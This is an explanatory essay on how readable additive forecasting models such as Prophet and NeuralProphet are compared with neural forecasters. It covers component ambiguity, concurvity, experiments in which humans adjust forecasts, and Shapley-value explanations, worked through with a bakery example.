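When an additive model and a neural network are equally accurate, the usual reason to prefer the additive model is that a person can read it. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) gives an example from a Prophet model of food sales at Walmart. The model forecast 70 units for Memorial Day 2016 by starting from a general level of 72, subtracting 28.4 for the time of year and 16.5 for Monday, and adding 43.1 for the holiday. A manager who remembers past Memorial Days can judge whether 43 extra units is plausible.

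The components always add up to the forecast, but individual components can still be wrong. Past sales constrain the sum, and many different sets of components can have the same sum.

### A fault that the components exposed

A software bug shows the practical value of a component plot. In *Prophet: A Hidden Seasonality Bug*, Ericsson Cognitive Labs (2026) describes a large forecasting project in which some Prophet models gave sensible forecasts and others, trained on similar data, failed badly. The team reproduced the problem with page-view data for Peyton Manning. Two copies of the data passed a test for equality, but Prophet fitted one well and the other terribly.

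The trend was nearly the same in both models, but the seasonal curves looked completely different. That led the team to the code for the Fourier terms. Prophet's code treated stored dates as nanoseconds, but one copy of the software stored them in microseconds. Every date in that copy came out 1,000 times too small, so the "weekly" cycle took 7,000 days to repeat. Prophet gave no warning of the bug, which version 1.3.0 fixed.

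The forecast plot alone showed that something was wrong, and the components narrowed down where. But someone had to look at the components, which is impractical for thousands of series.

### One year of data: trend or season?

Suppose the bakery's sales rise steadily from 10 to 20 cakes a day during its first year. The obvious description is a trend of 10 cakes a year and no yearly cycle. Another is a flat trend at 15 cakes and a yearly cycle that climbs from January to December, then drops back at New Year. The second description works because sine waves can add up to a straight line. For t between 0 and 1,

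t = 1/2 − (1/π)·[sin(2πt) + sin(4πt)/2 + sin(6πt)/3 + …]

If t is the time in years, every wave on the right repeats yearly, so all of them could belong to the seasonal component. The line and the sum of the waves are identical over a single year and differ only afterwards, when the line keeps rising and the waves repeat.

Prophet uses only the first ten waves, which reproduce 94% of the line's variance. For the bakery, they differ from the line by about 0.7 cakes on a typical day, small compared with the daily noise of 4 cakes. But one week into the second year, the trend version forecasts 20.2 cakes and the ten-wave version forecasts 11.5.

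When the model includes both a slope and a yearly cycle, regression can estimate the slope only from the 6% of the trend line's variation that the cycle's waves cannot reproduce. With a year of daily sales and noise of 4 cakes, including the cycle raises the standard error of the yearly growth from 0.7 to 3.0 cakes. Changepoints add to the ambiguity because a trend that bends up and then down can look like a busy summer.

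With only twelve monthly values, the waves that make up the yearly cycle can match any history exactly, so the split between trend and yearly cycle comes entirely from Prophet's priors. The priors on the initial slope and the seasonal weights are weak, so small differences in software can change the result. *Warn when yearly seasonality is forced on with insufficient history* (anp-exe, 2026) cites a case in which the same twelve monthly points gave a forecast of 2.9 million on one computer and −12.4 million on another. It proposes a warning whenever a user turns on the yearly cycle with less than 730 days of data, because the instability is "fundamental to the math".

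A second year of data largely resolves the ambiguity between trend and seasonality. If sales are growing, each month's sales are higher than those of the same month a year earlier, which a repeating yearly cycle alone cannot produce.

### Effects that move together

The same problem can last indefinitely if two inputs always change together. Say the bakery offers a discount every Saturday and on no other day, and sells 9 extra cakes on Saturdays. The Saturday effect could be 6 and the discount effect 3, or the reverse. Both versions make the same forecasts until the owner moves the discount to Tuesday. Then the first predicts 3 extra cakes on Tuesday and the second predicts 6. A forecaster can ignore the ambiguity while the old pattern continues, but not when using the model to plan a change.

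When the effects are curves, statisticians call this concurvity, meaning that one component is close to a combination of the others. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, show that it can be hard to detect from accuracy. They fitted additive neural models to artificial data in which three inputs directly affected the target. The RMSE was 0.528 with those three inputs and 0.539 when they replaced one with a related input that had no direct effect. The gap is about as large as the variation between training runs, yet the second model fits a curve that looks like a real effect to an input that has no direct effect.

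Concurvity can also arise between two seasonal cycles. The seventh wave of a weekly cycle repeats seven times a week, so it is identical to the first wave of the daily cycle. The model can add any amount to one and subtract it from the other without changing the forecast. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, produced this effect in NeuralProphet by giving both cycles 400 pairs of waves. The model fit well, but the two components contained large, rapid swings that cancelled each other out. NeuralProphet's default weekly order of 3 avoids the overlap but fit their data less well.

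Their remedy adds a penalty to the training objective:

λ × average absolute correlation between pairs of components

With this penalty, the complex NeuralProphet model separated the daily and weekly patterns and remained about as accurate. Zhang and colleagues object that uncorrelated components can still depend on each other nonlinearly. When two inputs are identical, the penalty also makes the model pick one of them arbitrarily. They recommend showing an expert several equally accurate models instead of one. A forecaster can do a quick version of this by refitting the model with different priors and checking which components change.

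Lags blur the components too. As in the Silverkite example, the weekly curve then shows only what the lags have left over.

### A test with known components

Real series do not come with their true components, so Triebe and colleagues tested Prophet and NeuralProphet on artificial ones. They used seven combinations of components and generated five series for each, every one with 6,000 daily values. The possible ingredients were:

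- a trend that rises to a random date and then falls
- a 30-day cycle and a 365-day cycle, each built from five pairs of waves
- 25 events on random dates
- a regressor with known future values
- a second-order autoregression
- a lagged regressor that acts through its last three values

They added noise, fitted both models and compared each estimated component with the true one. They centred every component on zero before scoring, because a constant can move from one component to another without changing the forecast.

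Prophet and NeuralProphet both recovered the monthly cycle, the events and the known-future regressor almost perfectly, but estimated the yearly cycle poorly. Part of the reason may be that slow waves are hard to separate from a flexible trend. Triebe and colleagues suggest that the data contained too few years, but this is doubtful because 6,000 days cover more than 16 years and, with independent noise, a yearly wave is as easy to estimate as a monthly one. NeuralProphet's error on the trend was a fraction of Prophet's.

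NeuralProphet also recovered the lagged regressor much better than Prophet, which has no such component and so was given a prediction of zero. But NeuralProphet's autoregressive component was not significantly more accurate than a prediction of zero. The true component was a separate process added to the rest, while NeuralProphet's lags are past values of the whole series, including its trend and seasons. Triebe and colleagues say this distinction largely does not matter in real applications. They are probably right about the forecast, because the sum can still be accurate, but the distinction matters a great deal to an analyst who reads the autoregressive plot as recent momentum, apart from the calendar. Fitting the calendar first and then the residuals, as described earlier for Prophet, avoids most of this confusion.

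The test was also easy, because the series had the same kinds of components as the models and far more history than most businesses keep. Good recovery here does not guarantee good recovery on real sales, where the true pattern may not be a sum of components.

### Correcting the model by hand

An analyst who finds a wrong component can change it. Taylor and Letham designed Prophet's settings around facts that a business already knows. The analyst can list holidays, set the logistic trend's capacity to 40 if the ovens can bake only 40 cakes a day, or make March 1 a changepoint if a second oven arrives then. Unlike a number typed over a forecast, the change applies to every later forecast, and colleagues can inspect it.

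Over a short horizon, some of these settings matter much more than others. Raising the bakery's slope by 0.02 cakes a day changes the forecast for a week from now by only 0.14 cakes, while the Mother's Day effect adds 9. A capacity matters even less unless sales are already close to it.

Visible components should also prevent double counting, such as adding 20 units for Memorial Day when the model has already added 43.

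Feddersen tested whether this works in practice. About 230 people, recruited online for their background or ambitions in management or sales, each reviewed 14-day Prophet forecasts for three Walmart food products. One group saw only the forecast, which they could drag up or down. Another also saw the components. A third could also edit the components, for example by redrawing the yearly curve. The table shows the error of the final forecast divided by Prophet's own error, so values above 1 mean people made the forecast worse.

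| Interface | Forecasts changed | Average relative error | Standard deviation | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 86% | 1.07 | 0.36 | 5.13 |
| Components visible | 78% | 1.05 | 0.22 | 4.74 |
| Components editable | 62% | 1.08 | 0.44 | 4.31 |

All three groups made the forecasts 5–8% worse on average, and the differences between the groups were not significant. People who saw the components tended to make smaller changes and had fewer very bad results. Editing the components led to larger changes and more very bad results among those who tried it, because a single adjustment to the weekly curve changes two weeks of forecasts. People who could edit the components reported understanding the model least.

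This was close to a worst case for human judgment, because the participants had no information that Prophet lacked and a bonus rewarded improvements without penalising mistakes. Feddersen planned a more realistic task, in which participants knew that Monday and Tuesday sales had recently changed, but dropped it after people in a ten-person trial found the experiment overwhelming. The task with the plain interface also paid best per hour, so it may have attracted more experienced workers.

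On average, people improved the forecasts only for products where simple exponential smoothing was more accurate than Prophet. An automatic comparison with that baseline could have found the same weak forecasts.

Evidence from companies is somewhat better. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Human adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products, though this varied between datasets. An earlier study of four supply-chain companies, summarised in *Forecasting: theory and practice* (2020), found that downward adjustments helped more than upward ones, and large adjustments more than small ones. This is probably because planners make large cuts only after learning something definite, such as the loss of a customer, while small increases often reflect optimism.

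Human judgment helps most when it adds information the model leaves out. *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (2024) cites a study which found that people's adjustments could improve forecasts during promotions, particularly when the statistical model did not include the promotion. The paper also cites an experiment in which people made fewer harmful adjustments, but kept the useful ones, when they had to explicitly request an adjustment or give a reason for it.

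Planners can adjust neural forecasts as well as additive ones. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026), a language model revises a finished forecast through a limited set of actions and has to support each with evidence. The additive model has the narrower advantage of showing what the forecast already includes. There is still no good evidence that editing Prophet's components, as opposed to its output, makes short-horizon forecasts more accurate.

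### Explanations for neural forecasters

Researchers have developed several ways to explain a network's forecast after the fact. For a transformer, the simplest seems to be reading its attention weights, which show how much each position draws on the others. These weights may not reflect how much each time step affects the forecast, because later layers can amplify or discard what attention passes on, and after the first layer each position already mixes information from many times. Researchers still dispute how much the weights explain. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) cites both *Attention is not Explanation* and a reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*.

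Shapley values, which come from game theory, instead measure what happens when an input is missing. The method starts with all the inputs hidden, reveals them one at a time and records how much each one changes the result. An input's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders of revealing the inputs.

The averaging matters when two inputs carry the same information. Suppose a network's squared error is 10 when two lags are both hidden and 4 when at least one is visible. Hiding one lag at a time doesn't change the error, so that method scores both lags zero. In the Shapley calculation, whichever lag is revealed first reduces the error by 6, and the other reduces it by 0. Averaging over both orders gives each lag 3, so together they account for the whole improvement.

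In *TempShap*, Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores are faithful, meaning that they identify the inputs a network uses. They trained an LSTM, a transformer and DLinear to forecast 24 steps from the previous 24, using hourly climate data, hourly measurements from electrical transformers and daily exchange rates. They scored each variable at each time step separately. The climate data have 14 variables, giving 336 inputs and 2³³⁶ possible sets of visible inputs, so they sampled random orders of the inputs and paired each with its reverse. They prove that a single pair gives the exact scores for a linear model such as DLinear.

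They then replaced inputs with their training averages, starting with those that each method ranked highest. If a ranking is faithful, accuracy should drop sharply after the first few replacements. They computed the rankings on 24 test windows and measured accuracy on the next 24. Shapley rankings were more faithful than one-at-a-time scores across the datasets and types of model, and an artificial example confirmed that redundant inputs can cause the difference.

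This is good evidence that Shapley values describe a network's behaviour better than simpler scores do, but the test favours them because Zhao and colleagues calculated them with the same replacement by averages, and the same squared error, that they used to judge them. Replacing one hour's temperature with the yearly average can also create a history unlike any in the network's training data. Their main scores measure error, so they can explain a forecast only once the actual outcome is known. A variant based on the forecast itself avoids that limitation.

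Another approach trains a simple model to imitate the network, but the imitation can be as easy to read as a Prophet plot and still describe the network wrongly. *NVExplain* (2026) compares a version of its method that traces influence through the network's hidden states with one that also adds a simple imitation. In preliminary tests, the version with the imitation did well on the hourly transformer data but became less faithful on exchange rates, illness counts and weather.

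A Prophet plot cannot misrepresent Prophet in this way, because the components it shows are the model. If each component of an additive model is treated as one input, its Shapley value is the component itself, measured from a baseline. For a network, an explanation of one forecast may not hold for the next, because the contribution of Monday's sales may change when Tuesday's sales do. The bakery's owner could also correct Prophet by changing its Mother's Day effect from 9 to 12, but cannot correct a network by changing a Shapley value.

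A Shapley value shows how much a network relied on the Saturday discount, and a component shows how much Prophet attributed to it, but neither shows how many extra cakes the discount sells. To find that out, the owner has to offer the discount on another day.
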